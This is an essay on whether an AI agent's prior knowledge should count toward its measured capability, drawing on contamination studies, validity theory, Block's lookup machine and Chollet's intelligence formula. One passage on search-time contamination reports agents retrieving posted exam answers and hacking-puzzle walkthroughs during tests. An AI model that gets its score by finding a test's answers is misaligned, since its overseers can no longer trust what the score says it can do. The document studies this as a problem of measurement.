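# Should prior domain knowledge count as part of an AI agent's capability?

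## What is mixed together in an agent's score?

An AI agent is a computer system that pursues a goal over many steps with little human help. It is usually built around a large language model, a program that has learned from a vast body of text to produce more text. Other software gives the model observations and tools such as a web browser, carries out the actions it chooses, and returns the results so that it can choose again. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of governments, published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) as a guide for outside testers. It uses "agent" only for systems that use tools, run in such a loop and determine for themselves how to do a task. The goal can be very broad. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of agents already in use, includes only systems that can pursue objectives as open-ended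 as "make money" through long-term planning.

Evaluators often test agents in outcome-scored environments, where only the result of a long run counts. The agent plays a game or manages a simulated business for hundreds or thousands of steps, and its score is the level it reached or the money it holds at the end. In Vending-Bench, a well-known example, a model runs a simulated vending-machine business. This method is useful because nobody has to grade individual steps and the agent can succeed in ways the designers did not foresee. But an agent may do well because it already knew the game or the trade, because it worked things out during the run, or, presumably most often, because of both. Evaluators disagree about whether prior knowledge belongs in a measure of capability.

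Two agents can reach the same score in different ways. Suppose each runs a simulated corner shop for fifty weeks and ends with a profit of $10,000. The recalling agent has learned a lot about retailing from text. On the first day it picks a suitable wholesaler and applies the standard markup to each line of goods. It changes little afterwards and makes $200 every week. The experimenting agent lacks this knowledge. It spends ten weeks trying out prices and suppliers, losing $100 a week, then settles on prices that suit this particular street and makes $275 a week for the remaining forty. The first agent's total is 50 × $200 = $10,000, and the second's is 40 × $275 − 10 × $100 = $10,000.

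An owner who wants someone to run another ordinary shop for ten weeks should pick the recalling agent, which would earn $2,000, while the experimenting agent would lose $1,000. If the new shop sold goods that nobody had ever priced, the standard markups would be useless. The recalling agent might still do well there, but its $10,000 isn't evidence that it would, because it never had to find prices by experimenting.

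Real tests have the same problem. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out that an agent that fixes a software bug may have understood the code or may have copied the fix from the project's version history. They add that a low score may reflect a lack of ability or a bottleneck in the surrounding software. They recommend reading the logs, the step-by-step records of a run. In the shop, this would help a good deal, because the logs would show ten weeks of price trials. Recall is harder to spot, because a model that sets a price at twice the wholesale cost may not write down where it got the idea.

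### Kinds of prior knowledge

Prior knowledge here means anything relevant to a task that an agent knows before the run begins. It ranges from facts that are useful in only one test to ideas that are useful almost everywhere.

| Kind of knowledge | In the invented shop | Is it contamination? |
|---|---|---|
| The test's own answers | The price list that earns most in this simulation | Almost everyone agrees that it is |
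| Facts about this environment | A map of the street; another player's week-by-week walkthrough | Most say yes, if finding these things out was part of the test |
| Domain knowledge | Standard retail margins; how wholesalers give discounts | Evaluators disagree |
| General strategies | Change one price at a time; keep some cash in reserve | Few would say so |
| Core knowledge priors | Goods do not vanish from shelves; ten is more than nine; customers have aims | Almost nobody says so |

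Core knowledge priors are basic notions, such as objects, number, space and agents, that people have from early childhood. The researcher François Chollet's definition of intelligence discounts prior knowledge, but even he allows a test to assume these priors.

Contamination occurs when exposure to test material before the test makes a score overstate the quality the test is meant to measure. Everyone who uses the word includes leaked answers, but researchers disagree about what else counts. In *A Taxonomy for Data Contamination in Large Language Models*, Palavalli, Bertsch and Gormley (2024) criticize the subtle differences between researchers' definitions and offer a formal one. Let D be the test set, a list of questions with their correct answers. Contamination is any leak of information that gives a signal of the correct answer to at least one item in D. The leaked material is f(D), where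 f stands for whatever happened to the test on its way into the training data. Someone may have copied it whole, kept a few items, paraphrased them, or dropped the questions and left the answers, and a disguised leak counts as much as a verbatim one. "Prior task understanding", meaning skill at a kind of task that a model gained from other sources, does not count, so the recalling agent is not contaminated under this definition.

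Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) draw the boundary differently in *Measuring AI Reasoning*, where they treat a model's exposure to a benchmark's practice examples as "task contamination". They want to measure reasoning, which they define as a search through intermediate steps. In their example, a model that has seen three school mathematics problems may have to reason through the fourth, while one that has seen 10,000 can answer the next by something closer to muscle memory. The same argument would cast doubt on the score of an agent that had read 10,000 accounts of shop pricing, even if none of them described the simulation.

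Scores alone cannot settle where the boundary lies. Palavalli and colleagues gave GPT-2 Large, a small, old language model, extra training either on test items or on the same number of other items from the same datasets. Both kinds of training raised performance by about the same amount in their summarization tests. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, found something similar with Olmo 3, a newer model whose training data are public. They trained it on reworded equivalents of half the puzzles in a reasoning benchmark called MuSR. Accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points both on those puzzles and on the other half, which the model had not seen. Training on texts that only resembled the puzzles barely changed accuracy. Accuracy also did not improve on a related set of detective puzzles, but this is weak evidence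 because Olmo 3 was close to guessing on that set.

This "soft" contamination is common. Spiesberger and colleagues searched part of Olmo 3's training data and found at least one equivalent for every problem in MBPP, a set of basic programming exercises, and for 76% of a harder set of problems from the programming-contest site CodeForces. None of the standard filters they tried removed more than 6.5% of the equivalents.

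Palavalli and colleagues would regard practice on sibling items as legitimate preparation, while Spiesberger and colleagues regard the resulting gain as a distortion. They hardly disagree about how such practice affects a score. It is probably more useful to ask how well the gain carries over to other tasks. Knowledge of retail margins that helps in any shop is fully domain knowledge, whereas a trick that helps in only one simulator is much closer to a leaked answer. However, both experiments used short question-and-answer or summarization tasks, and the effect may differ in long agent runs.

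### Where the knowledge sits

An agent can get a fact about retail margins in several ways. The fact may be stored in the model's weights, the numerical values set during training. The agent may look it up during the run. Or developers may have written it into the harness, the software that gives the model its observations, memory and tools.

Knowledge in the weights is the hardest to audit, because an evaluator who cannot inspect the training data has no direct way to tell what the model saw. Spiesberger and colleagues therefore used a model with open data for their main experiments.

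Knowledge that an agent looks up during a test raises the same worry as prior knowledge. In *Search-Time Data Contamination*, Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025) tested three search agents from the company Perplexity on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-written questions. For about 3% of the questions, the agents retrieved a copy of the exam, with answers, from the dataset-sharing site Hugging Face. Blocking the site cut accuracy on those questions by roughly 15%. Web search as a whole roughly tripled one agent's score, and blocking Hugging Face removed only a modest part of that gain. Much of the rest may have come from legitimate research, though leaked answers also appear in papers and blogs.

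Maia Hamin and Benjamin Edelman (2025), of the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, call it "solution contamination" when an agent reaches information that improperly reveals the solution. In Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, they found agents searching the internet for walkthroughs and answers, and at least 0.3% of the logged runs succeeded this way. A shopkeeping agent that looks up wholesale prices is doing what any shopkeeper would do, but if it finds a posted solution to the simulation, its score no longer measures how well it can run a shop.

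The harness is easy to overlook because published scores are usually listed under the model's name alone. *Mingbird* (2026), which describes a harness for small models, attributes most of the domain knowledge to the model and the procedural knowledge of how to carry out a task reliably to the harness. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026) report an extreme case in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*. Their benchmark asks an agent to collect trade records from a faulty data service, remove the duplicates and submit a clean set. The original harness handled the retries, the duplicates and the submission itself. Two leading models scored 97.5 out of 100 on it, and a simple script with no language model scored 96.8. The grading was also so lax that invented records earned the same mark as correct ones. When the researchers returned the decisions to the models and checked the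 records against the truth, eight models that had been indistinguishable received scores ranging from zero to 0.974 on a scale of 0 to 1. Neither change was enough on its own. Zhang and colleagues add that an evaluator who prefers to leave the decisions in the harness can honestly relabel the score as the performance of the whole system.

Less extreme harnesses can still change scores a lot. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) report in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* that the model Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9% of the software tasks in SWE-bench Pro with a standard harness and 55.4% with Claude Code, a coding product from the model's developer, Anthropic. That 9.5-point gain is nearly twice the 4.9-point spread among the six leading models with the standard harness. Not all of the gain comes from knowledge, since a harness also provides memory and ways to recover from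 errors.

*Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) quotes a passage in which Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig hold that an agent lacks autonomy to the extent that it relies on its designer's prior knowledge instead of its own perception and learning. A shop harness with a built-in table of markups plainly falls short of this standard. It is less clear how the standard applies to an agent that recalls the margins, since nobody wrote them into its weights by hand but it did not learn them in the shop either.

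### Two ways for a test to fail

Psychologists dealt with mixed scores long before language models existed, and AI evaluators have borrowed their vocabulary. A construct is the quality a test is meant to measure. Mathematical reasoning, for example, can't be observed directly, so a tester infers it from answers to problems. Construct validity is the degree to which the score supports that inference. Samuel Messick argued in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995) that validity belongs to the interpretation of a score, not to the test itself. The shop's $10,000 may therefore be good evidence of skill at running ordinary shops but poor evidence of skill at mastering an unfamiliar business.

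Messick described two ways a test can go wrong. The first, construct-irrelevant variance, occurs when a test measures something it should not. This can make the test too hard for some people, as when difficult prose in a history exam holds back weak readers who know their history. It can also make the test too easy. A sight-reading test is meant to show how well a musician plays unfamiliar music, but it can't do so if the musician has already practised the piece. The second problem, construct underrepresentation, occurs when a test is too narrow and leaves out part of what it should measure, like a driving test held entirely in a car park. Messick thought both threats were present in every assessment.

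People who would discount prior knowledge take adaptation as their construct, meaning the ability to work out unfamiliar rules, goals or conditions during a run and to plan with what was found. They see an agent that relies on recall as like the musician playing a practised piece, and say its score contains construct-irrelevant variance. They can also object that a familiar shop underrepresents adaptation, since a well-read agent hardly needs any. People who would count prior knowledge take deployable competence as their construct, meaning how well a system does a kind of work as it stands, whatever mix of knowledge and adaptation it uses. They say a test set in an invented world with invented goods underrepresents that competence, because it leaves out most of what a good shopkeeper relies on. They can also object that such a test adds difficulty that is irrelevant to an owner who only wants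 to sell groceries.

Messick called the question of what counts as irrelevant "tricky and contentious", and his treatment of it shows that the answer depends on the test's purpose. Reading skill distorts the score on a test of subject knowledge. But if the tester only wants to predict performance in a job that requires both, then both are relevant. Similarly, an owner who wants to forecast takings in an ordinary shop has no reason to adjust the agent's score for its prior knowledge of margins.

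Recent work on AI testing has adopted this framework, but so far it has done more to clarify the dispute than to settle it. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) lists training on test items, close paraphrases or even benchmark formats as a threat to validity, because a model can then answer by recognition. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) applies both of Messick's errors by name to experiments on people using AI tools. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) examines 56 benchmarks for convergent and discriminant validity, that is, whether scores agree with other measures of the same quality and diverge from measures of different ones.

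*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest survey, with 29 experts reviewing 445 language-model benchmarks. About 78% of the benchmarks came with a definition of what they were supposed to measure, and nearly half of those definitions were contested. About 61% treated what they measured as a composite of several abilities, and the survey gives agents' capabilities as one example. Only 53% offered any evidence of construct validity.

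Bean and colleagues note that reasoning is hard to separate from what a model already knows. For benchmarks that require world knowledge but aren't intended to measure it, they suggest testing that knowledge directly and adjusting the score. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science likewise advises evaluators to measure the components of a construct separately. In the shop, evaluators might give a quiz on retail margins before opening day. The quiz would show that the recalling agent had the knowledge, but not how much of the $10,000 came from using it.

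## Does it matter where a competence came from?

Even if an evaluator showed that nearly all of the recalling agent's $10,000 came from knowledge it had before opening day, it wouldn't be obvious that the agent is any worse at running a shop. Philosophers have argued for more than forty years about a more extreme case, a machine that only looks things up.

### A machine that looks up its replies

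Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) argues against the idea that intelligence is only a matter of behaviour. The idea is associated with Alan Turing's test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Before arguing against it, Block tried to state the idea in its strongest form. Because a judge may be gullible and an intelligent machine may have reasons to play dumb, he defined intelligence as the capacity to reply sensibly in a typed conversation, whatever the other party types, rather than as passing the test. By "intelligence" he meant having thought or reason at all, not being cleverer than somebody else.

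Block then described a machine that has this capacity. People can type only so much in an hour, and English has a finite number of words, so the number of possible hour-long conversations is finite. A very large team of programmers lists all the conversations in which one party replies sensibly throughout, perhaps by deciding what Block's Aunt Bertha would say at each turn, and stores the list in the machine. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that open with it, picks one at random and types the next line. When the judge answers, the machine does the same with the conversations that begin with all three lines, and so on until the hour is up.

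The machine can reply sensibly to anything, so it meets the definition. But Block holds that it "has the intelligence of a toaster", because it only searches a list and the programmers did all the thinking. If he is right, intelligence depends on how a system produces its behaviour, not only on whether that behaviour is sensible, a view he calls psychologism.

Block argues that this reasoning still allows a machine to be intelligent even though people designed it. If designers gave a machine general ways of learning and solving problems, any intelligence it showed would be its own, just as ours is our own even though we owe much of it to our parents. But when the lookup machine makes a good pun, it is repeating one that a programmer thought of.

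In a footnote, Block says that the machine is unintelligent because its information processing is elementary, not because of where its replies came from. The same machine would be just as unintelligent if a cosmic accident had produced it, with no programmers involved. It lacks a certain richness of processing, which he tentatively links to abstract principles of learning and problem solving, though he admits that he can't say much more about it. He does not require the processing to resemble ours, and he thinks it would be chauvinism to call Martians unintelligent because their minds work differently.

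The best-known objection is that the machine would be too large to build. Block takes an old estimate that English has about 10³⁰ grammatical sentences of twenty words and assumes, arbitrarily, that 10¹⁵ of them make sense. If an hour's conversation takes 100 sentences, there are (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. Block replies that he is refuting a claim about what intelligence is, so the machine only has to be logically possible. He adds that programmers could save space by using an 850-word vocabulary or storing shared openings only once, but concedes that this only postpones the problem of exponential growth. The philosopher Daniel Dennett suggested adding to the definition that an intelligent system must avoid an exponentially growing search. Block answers that this is a condition on what happens inside the machine, so anyone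 who adopts it has accepted psychologism.

I think this reply succeeds against a definition of intelligence, but evaluators only ever meet machines that exist.

No real agent can store a reply to every possible input, so success across a wide range of unforeseen inputs is good evidence that it is doing more than looking up answers. This holds only if the inputs vary. If a game always starts the same way and responds the same way to the same moves, an agent can win it with one stored sequence of moves.

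A very simple program can pass a narrow test. In *AI Evaluation* (2014), José Hernández-Orallo describes a program of fewer than 1,000 lines that averaged about 96 on twelve IQ tests, close to the human average. Its two programmers had seen the kinds of question beforehand and wrote the program to handle them. They said it was not intelligent.

Some philosophers still hold that only behaviour matters. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, argues that the lookup machine lacks intelligence because of the nature of its linguistic behaviour, not because of its internal processes. An evaluator may not need to take sides, because either view gives a reason to test a real agent's behaviour under more varied conditions.

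### What a model can do if it tries

In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Jacqueline Harding and Nathaniel Sharadin argue that, roughly, a model can do something if it would reliably succeed were it to try. More precisely, a model can do X if and only if there is some set of background conditions, such as a way of wording the prompt, under which it reliably succeeds at X across a suitable range of cases whenever it tries.

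A model "tries" to do X when the best explanation of its output is that the output is directed at X. This does not require a will. Harding and Sharadin propose a test for whether a model is trying. Suppose a model is asked for 23 + 34 and answers 57. If it is adding, changing 23 to 24 should change the answer, but replacing the plus sign with the word "plus" should not. A model instructed to output 57 whatever the question would also give the correct answer, but it would fail the test because its answer would stay the same when the numbers changed.

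Harding and Sharadin need this condition because a system can succeed reliably for the wrong reason. Their example is Kevin, who sorts Ming vases from forgeries without a mistake because he has seen every vase in the test and memorised the labels. His perfect score shows that he can recognise those vases, but it is no evidence that he can detect forgeries in general. Still, an auctioneer who handled only those vases could sensibly employ him. Harding and Sharadin say that he has the ability in that setting but lacks the general ability. They add that if he had memorised every Ming vase there is, it would be fair to say that he can detect forgeries.

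On Harding and Sharadin's account, whether a model has a capability depends on the range of conditions over which it succeeds, not on when or how it acquired what it knows. Block's machine has a reply for every conversation, so they could probably grant that it can converse, while Block denies that it thinks.

Origin does matter as evidence, though. Someone who learns that Kevin has seen the vases before should expect less of him on new ones, even though his abilities have not changed. Contamination works the same way. Finding a test's answers in a model's training data removes a reason to think the model has the ability, but does not show that the model lacks it.

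The account also helps classify knowledge that developers put in the harness. Harding and Sharadin treat most of the software around a model as background conditions, but they suggest counting a feature as part of the model if it stays fixed across all evaluations. By that standard, a table of markups belongs to a shopkeeping agent if it always comes with the agent, but not if evaluators add it for one test.

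### Three ways to earn $10,000

A third agent in the simulated shop, the walkthrough agent, has memorised another player's orders and prices for all fifty weeks and repeats them. Like the other two, it finishes with $10,000. The recalling agent has also memorised its markup, but a markup is a general pricing method. The experimenting agent finds its prices during the run.

| | The same shop again | An ordinary shop with different costs | A shop selling goods that nobody has priced |
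|---|---|---|---|
| Walkthrough agent | Succeeds | Probably fails | Fails |
| Recalling agent | Succeeds | Succeeds | Unknown |
| Experimenting agent | Succeeds after early losses | Succeeds after early losses | Probably succeeds after early losses |

If the wholesale price of coffee doubles, the walkthrough agent charges the same as before, which shows that it was copying prices and not setting them. The recalling agent raises its price, so it is really setting prices. Similarly, few people would say that a pupil who learned long division from a teacher can't divide, just because somebody else invented the method. Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf (2024) make a similar distinction in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*. In their view, a model that relied on a giant table of memorised sums would not be competent at addition, but one that had learned a general procedure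 could be, even if no human adds that way.

So the agent that recalled its methods and the agent that found them by experiment can both run an ordinary shop. Their scores support different predictions only for the last column of the table, where the usual margins are useless.

Real agents are harder to sort than these invented ones. The experimenting agent's habit of changing one price at a time may have come from a textbook. If so, it worked out the prices using a method it recalled. One model can also contain both memorised answers and a general method. Millière and Rathkopf cite experiments on networks that learned modular addition, or clock arithmetic. A network could already have a general procedure and still get new sums wrong, because memorised answers interfered until further training removed them. Harding and Sharadin acknowledge that it's unclear how much an evaluator must reword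 a question to be sure the model isn't drawing on memorised material.

### Failing for the wrong reason

*Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, by the psychologist Chaz Firestone, mostly addresses the opposite error of concluding from a failure that a system lacks an ability. It draws on a distinction from linguistics between competence, which is what a system knows, and performance, which is what it does. For example, a native speaker who accidentally says "swimmed" still knows the past tense of "swim".

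Babies may drop their toys because they have poor control of their hands, even if they know something about gravity. When psychologists show them objects that rest on a surface and objects that float unsupported, babies look longer at the floating ones, as if surprised. A test that avoids a physical limitation doesn't always reveal a hidden ability, though. Researchers suspected that chimpanzees lacked only the vocal tract for speech, so they taught sign language to a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky. Nim learned some words and short phrases but never mastered the grammar.

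Firestone's distinction doesn't separate knowledge from adaptation. An English speaker who has never studied Mandarin can't understand it because they lack the knowledge, and Firestone counts this as a real lack of competence, however quickly they might learn. By the same reasoning, what the recalling agent knows about margins is part of its competence.

The distinction does complicate tests in unfamiliar settings. Millière and Rathkopf describe a dispute over letter puzzles, in which a model continues a pattern such as a change from ABC to ABE. Language models matched or beat the average person on these puzzles but did worse when researchers shuffled the alphabet. One group concluded that the models had no general ability to reason by analogy. Another replied that a shuffled alphabet forces the solver to count positions, which the models did badly without a tool for running code. Shuffling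 removed the help of a familiar alphabet but also added a counting task. A test set in an invented shop could have the same problem if it required an agent to keep track of fifty meaningless product names.

### Testing tasks and testing abilities

Hernández-Orallo distinguishes two kinds of evaluation. Task-oriented evaluation measures how well a system does a particular job, which he thinks suits specialised systems. Ability-oriented evaluation, which he recommends for general systems, measures a property, such as skill at reasoning or learning, that helps a system across many tasks, including ones that nobody prepared it for. *Just aware enough* (2026) applies the same distinction to recent AI and adds that evaluators need information about abilities to judge how a system will behave when conditions change or things go wrong.

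Hernández-Orallo is wary of built-in knowledge. When a system contains a lot of it, he says, one could fairly say that a test evaluates the researchers, and that Deep Blue's makers beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov with the help of a powerful computer. This may be a fair way to assign credit, but Deep Blue would have played just as well against its next opponent. Ability-oriented evaluation can also include knowledge. The standard catalogue of human abilities that he reproduces includes crystallised intelligence, which largely consists of what a person has already learned.

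He also allows that the difference between the two kinds of evaluation can be one of degree, with classes of tasks ranging from specific to general. His formula for average performance shows how this could work:

Φ = Σ p(μ) × E[R(μ)]

Here μ is a task in a chosen class, p(μ) is the weight the evaluator gives it, and E[R(μ)] is the agent's expected result on it. An evaluator who cares about ordinary shops puts nearly all the weight on them, while one who cares about adaptation puts it on unfamiliar businesses.

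The weights can determine which agent comes out ahead. Suppose each job lasts twenty weeks and the recalling agent only breaks even in shops where its markups are useless. In an ordinary shop, it makes 20 × $200 = $4,000. The experimenting agent makes 10 × $275 − 10 × $100 = $1,750 in either kind of shop. If a share q of the jobs are in ordinary shops, the recalling agent averages $4,000 × q, which is more than $1,750 when q is above about 44%. Two evaluators could agree on all these figures and still rank the agents differently because they expect or care about different work.

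### How much of the dispute is about a word?

People use "capability" for both quantities. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) defines it as a stable pattern of performance across groups of similar test items. An agent can show such a pattern through recall alone. By contrast, *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* quotes a group of scholars who argue that solving a set of olympiad problems does not establish expert-level mathematical reasoning, because that capability also requires common sense and adaptability.

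One way to test whether a dispute is verbal is to restate it without the disputed word. Without "capability", both sides can agree that the recalling agent is likely to do well in ordinary shops, that its profit is weak evidence about unfamiliar businesses, and that the walkthrough agent has shown very little. To that extent they disagreed only about the word, which one side used for deployable competence and the other for adaptation.

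But they can still disagree about facts. Someone who thinks most valuable work resembles work that people have already written about will expect prior knowledge to help an agent with more of its tasks than someone who thinks unfamiliar problems come up constantly, even in ordinary jobs. It is also unclear whether adaptation is a single quantity. An agent might adapt well to an unfamiliar shop because it knows a great deal about other shops, yet be helpless in an unfamiliar game.

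A shop owner and a regulator can also disagree about priorities. The shop owner loses little by ignoring how an agent would perform in a business the owner will never enter. The regulator, who has to decide whether an agent is safe to release, may care most about situations nobody has thought to test. If a developer publishes only one number, it will probably serve one of them badly.

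## Why discount prior knowledge?

A regulator concerned about untested situations has good reason to discount what an agent knew before the test. Chollet (2019) makes the fullest case for this in *On the Measure of Intelligence*. He argues that a high score on a task is weak evidence of a system's intelligence, because developers can raise its skill with prior knowledge or training data.

### How developers buy skill

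In people, skill is usually good evidence of intelligence. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong player must have learned it, and someone who can learn chess can probably learn many other things. Chollet points out that this inference fails for machines. Deep Blue's engineers built a champion chess computer, but neither its program nor what they learned from building it was much use outside similar board games.

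Developers can make a system more skilled without making it more intelligent by building knowledge in, as the programmers of Block's lookup machine did. Training data can have the same effect, though this is less obvious because a system that learns seems more intelligent than one that doesn't. Chollet gives the example of a table that stores situations from a video game, each with a good move. When a new situation comes up, the program finds the most similar one in the table and makes the same move. Developers can generate as much play as they like, so the table can eventually cover any video game. But however much data they add, the program never gets better at handling situations unlike the ones it has stored.

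Chollet saw something similar in OpenAI Five, a system that beat top human players at the video game Dota 2 after training on the equivalent of 45,000 years of play. When OpenAI let the public play against it, non-champion players found within days how to beat it reliably. It had also trained on only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters.

He accepts that skill is the right thing to measure if a developer wants a system for only one task, as the owner of an ordinary shop might. His argument is about systems that must handle things their developers did not plan for. He proposes testing these for "developer-aware generalization", the ability to handle situations that neither the system nor its developer has met before. An agent with a table of markups in its harness would not show this ability by running a shop it had never seen, because its developer had seen shops like it.

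### Chollet's formula

Chollet defines intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency, meaning how efficiently a system turns priors and experience into skill at new tasks. He makes this precise using algorithmic information theory, which measures the information in a string of symbols s by its complexity H(s), the length of the shortest computer program that prints it. A million alternating zeros and ones have low complexity because a very short program can print them. H(s | k) is the length of the shortest program that prints s when it can also read k, so it measures how much of the information in s is missing from k.

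Let S be the shortest program that does a task well enough, and let A be the agent before it starts practising. The agent's priors, P, are the share of S that A already contains:

P = [H(S) − H(S | A)] / H(S)

Experience, E, is the share of S that practice makes available. At each step t the agent, now in state Aₜ, receives some data dₜ. Only information that is relevant to the solution and new to the agent counts:

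E = Σ [H(S | Aₜ) − H(S | Aₜ, dₜ)] / H(S)

Generalization difficulty, GD, is the share of S that is still missing after both. Chollet represents the lessons of practice by R, the shortest program that would have done as well as possible in the practice situations:

GD = H(S | R, A) / H(S)

If R also does well enough in the test, GD is zero, because the agent has nothing left to work out. The full formula is:

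Intelligence = average over tasks of [ω × θ × Σ p(C) × GD / (P + E)]

Here θ is the skill level the evaluator requires, and ω reflects how much the evaluator values reaching it. C is a curriculum, one possible course of practice, and p(C) is its probability. The sum includes only curricula that bring the agent to the required level, so an agent that reaches it half the time receives about half the credit. The average covers every task in a chosen scope, so an agent can't earn a high score by learning just one task efficiently.

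Suppose the recalling agent and the experimenting agent both practise in one shop and then must reach a profit target in a second shop with different customers. Both reach it every time. The shortest program that would do so is 1,000 bits long. Practice reveals 400 of those bits, but the recalling agent already knew 300 of them.

| | Recalling agent | Experimenting agent |
|---|---|---|
| Knew at the start | 800 bits (P = 0.8) | 200 bits (P = 0.2) |
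| Learned from practice | 100 bits (E = 0.1) | 400 bits (E = 0.4) |
| Still had to work out | 100 bits (GD = 0.1) | 400 bits (GD = 0.4) |
| GD / (P + E) | 0.1 / 0.9 ≈ 0.11 | 0.4 / 0.6 ≈ 0.67 |

If ω and θ are both 1, the experimenting agent scores six times as high, although the two agents have the same skill. An agent that started with a complete walkthrough of the second shop would have P = 1 and GD = 0, so it would score zero.

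Relevant prior knowledge lowers the score in two ways, because it increases P and leaves the agent less to work out. Irrelevant knowledge has little effect. For example, reading a great deal of French history hardly raises a language model's P for running a shop.

Chollet does not present this as the one true definition of intelligence. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary written as a dialogue, doubts that the everyday notion of intelligence reduces to skill-acquisition efficiency, though it accepts that such efficiency is a manifestation of it. An evaluator can care about the difference between the two agents without settling the definition.

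### What finishing Pokémon shows

Greg Kamradt is president of ARC Prize, a nonprofit that Chollet co-founded and that builds tests based on his definition. In *Measuring AGI*, a conference talk, Kamradt (2025) applies the argument to language models that play Pokémon, one of which had recently finished the game. He notes that their training data included a lot of Pokémon material. Finishing the game therefore doesn't show whether an agent learned to play as it went along or recalled what people had written about it.

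The agents may have done more than recall what they had read. Kamradt mentions that Claude, Anthropic's model, once got stuck in the same place for three days, so reading about the game was evidently not enough to play it well. He argues that the result has two possible explanations and that the test cannot separate them.

Kamradt makes a similar complaint about how researchers tested earlier agents on Atari video games. The developers knew the games, so they could build their understanding into the agents. He says some of the agents' performance was "borrowed from the developer". A developer could do this without intending to cheat, for instance by choosing a design that happens to suit the games. Hiding the test's answers from the agent would not prevent this, because the useful knowledge came from the developer.

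His remedy is to test an agent on 100 games that neither it nor its developer has seen. He would also withhold the usual instructions. An agent that learns it is in a racing game can draw on everything it has read about racing games before it makes a move.

### Why hidden puzzles were not enough

Chollet's own test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), was an early attempt at this kind of novelty. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has a different rule, and the rules are meant to require only core knowledge priors. ARC Prize now calls the original version ARC-AGI-1. In 2025 it released ARC-AGI-2, which has the same format but harder puzzles. Official scores for both versions come from unpublished puzzles.

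Models eventually did very well. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, 2026), a survey of work on the test, reports that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think scored more than 96% on ARC-AGI-1 and 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2. It cites human averages of 77% on the public evaluation puzzles of ARC-AGI-1 and 60% on ARC-AGI-2.

The test's makers doubt that these scores reflect adaptation alone. ARC Prize made the public and hidden puzzles of ARC-AGI-2 statistically similar, so that a solver's scores on the two sets should differ by less than one percentage point. This makes the scores comparable, but it also makes the public puzzles good practice for the hidden ones. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper by the ARC Prize Foundation, explains how a developer could create far more practice material. A model generates new puzzles and tries to solve them, a program checks the solutions, and the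 developer trains the model on the reasoning that worked. Repeating this can produce millions of puzzles. In Chollet's terms, this training raises P and lowers GD, because the model has seen so many similar puzzles that the hidden ones leave little to work out, even though none of them has leaked.

The foundation believes something like this has happened. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) presents the foundation's main evidence, which comes from a run of Gemini 3 Deep Think. People who solve ARC puzzles see colours, but the files store each colour as a digit. The prompt gave Gemini the digits and mentioned neither ARC nor colours. Even so, Gemini's reasoning included the phrase "Target is Green (3)" and paired magenta with 6, both of which match ARC's colour code. It is hard to see where Gemini could have got this code except from ARC material in its training data.

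That is good evidence of exposure but weak evidence that exposure raised the score, because knowing that 3 means green isn't enough to solve a puzzle. In a post about the same findings, ARC Prize (2025) says it can't tell whether the overfitting was intentional and isn't sure how much it helps.

*Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025) reports a preliminary experiment that tests the effect on scores more directly. The researchers replaced the digits in the public evaluation puzzles with arbitrary symbols, which should make no difference to a solver that has worked out the rule. The accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 fell substantially on both versions of ARC. The researchers conclude that training on ARC puzzles had overfitted the model to the digits. This is probably right, but language models may also process rows of punctuation marks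 less reliably for unrelated reasons, much as shuffling the alphabet adds a counting task to a letter puzzle.

Other entries show how much the preparation behind a score can vary. A team from the chipmaker NVIDIA won the 2025 ARC Prize competition with 24% on the hidden ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, under tight limits on computing power. NVIDIA lists synthetic data (artificially generated examples) among the three ideas behind the win, and Vahdati and colleagues say the winners needed hundreds of thousands of these examples. CompressARC, a tiny network that won another of the year's prizes, had no prior training. For each puzzle, it starts from random values and trains for about 20 minutes on that puzzle alone before answering. Chollet and colleagues report that it solved 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles. The two percentages aren't comparable because the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles are easier, and a network's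 design is itself a form of prior knowledge. But anyone who accepts Chollet's definition should find CompressARC's 20% more impressive than the number alone suggests.

The ARC Prize Foundation now holds that hidden tests must differ in kind from anything public. It followed that principle in building ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games without instructions.

### Can anyone measure what a model already knew?

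Nobody can put real numbers into Chollet's formula for a leading language model, because no general procedure can compute H and outsiders can't inspect the training data of a closed model. Chollet says that fully quantifying prior knowledge would generally be impractical. He recommends comparing only systems with similar priors, which seems to rule out most comparisons between people and language models.

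Kamradt said that he would ideally measure efficiency by dividing performance by the energy and training data a system had used. Since developers of closed models don't disclose these figures, ARC Prize uses proxies such as cost and the number of actions an agent takes. But an action count only measures efficiency during the test. An agent that had trained on a million similar games might need very few actions in a new one and would look like a fast learner.

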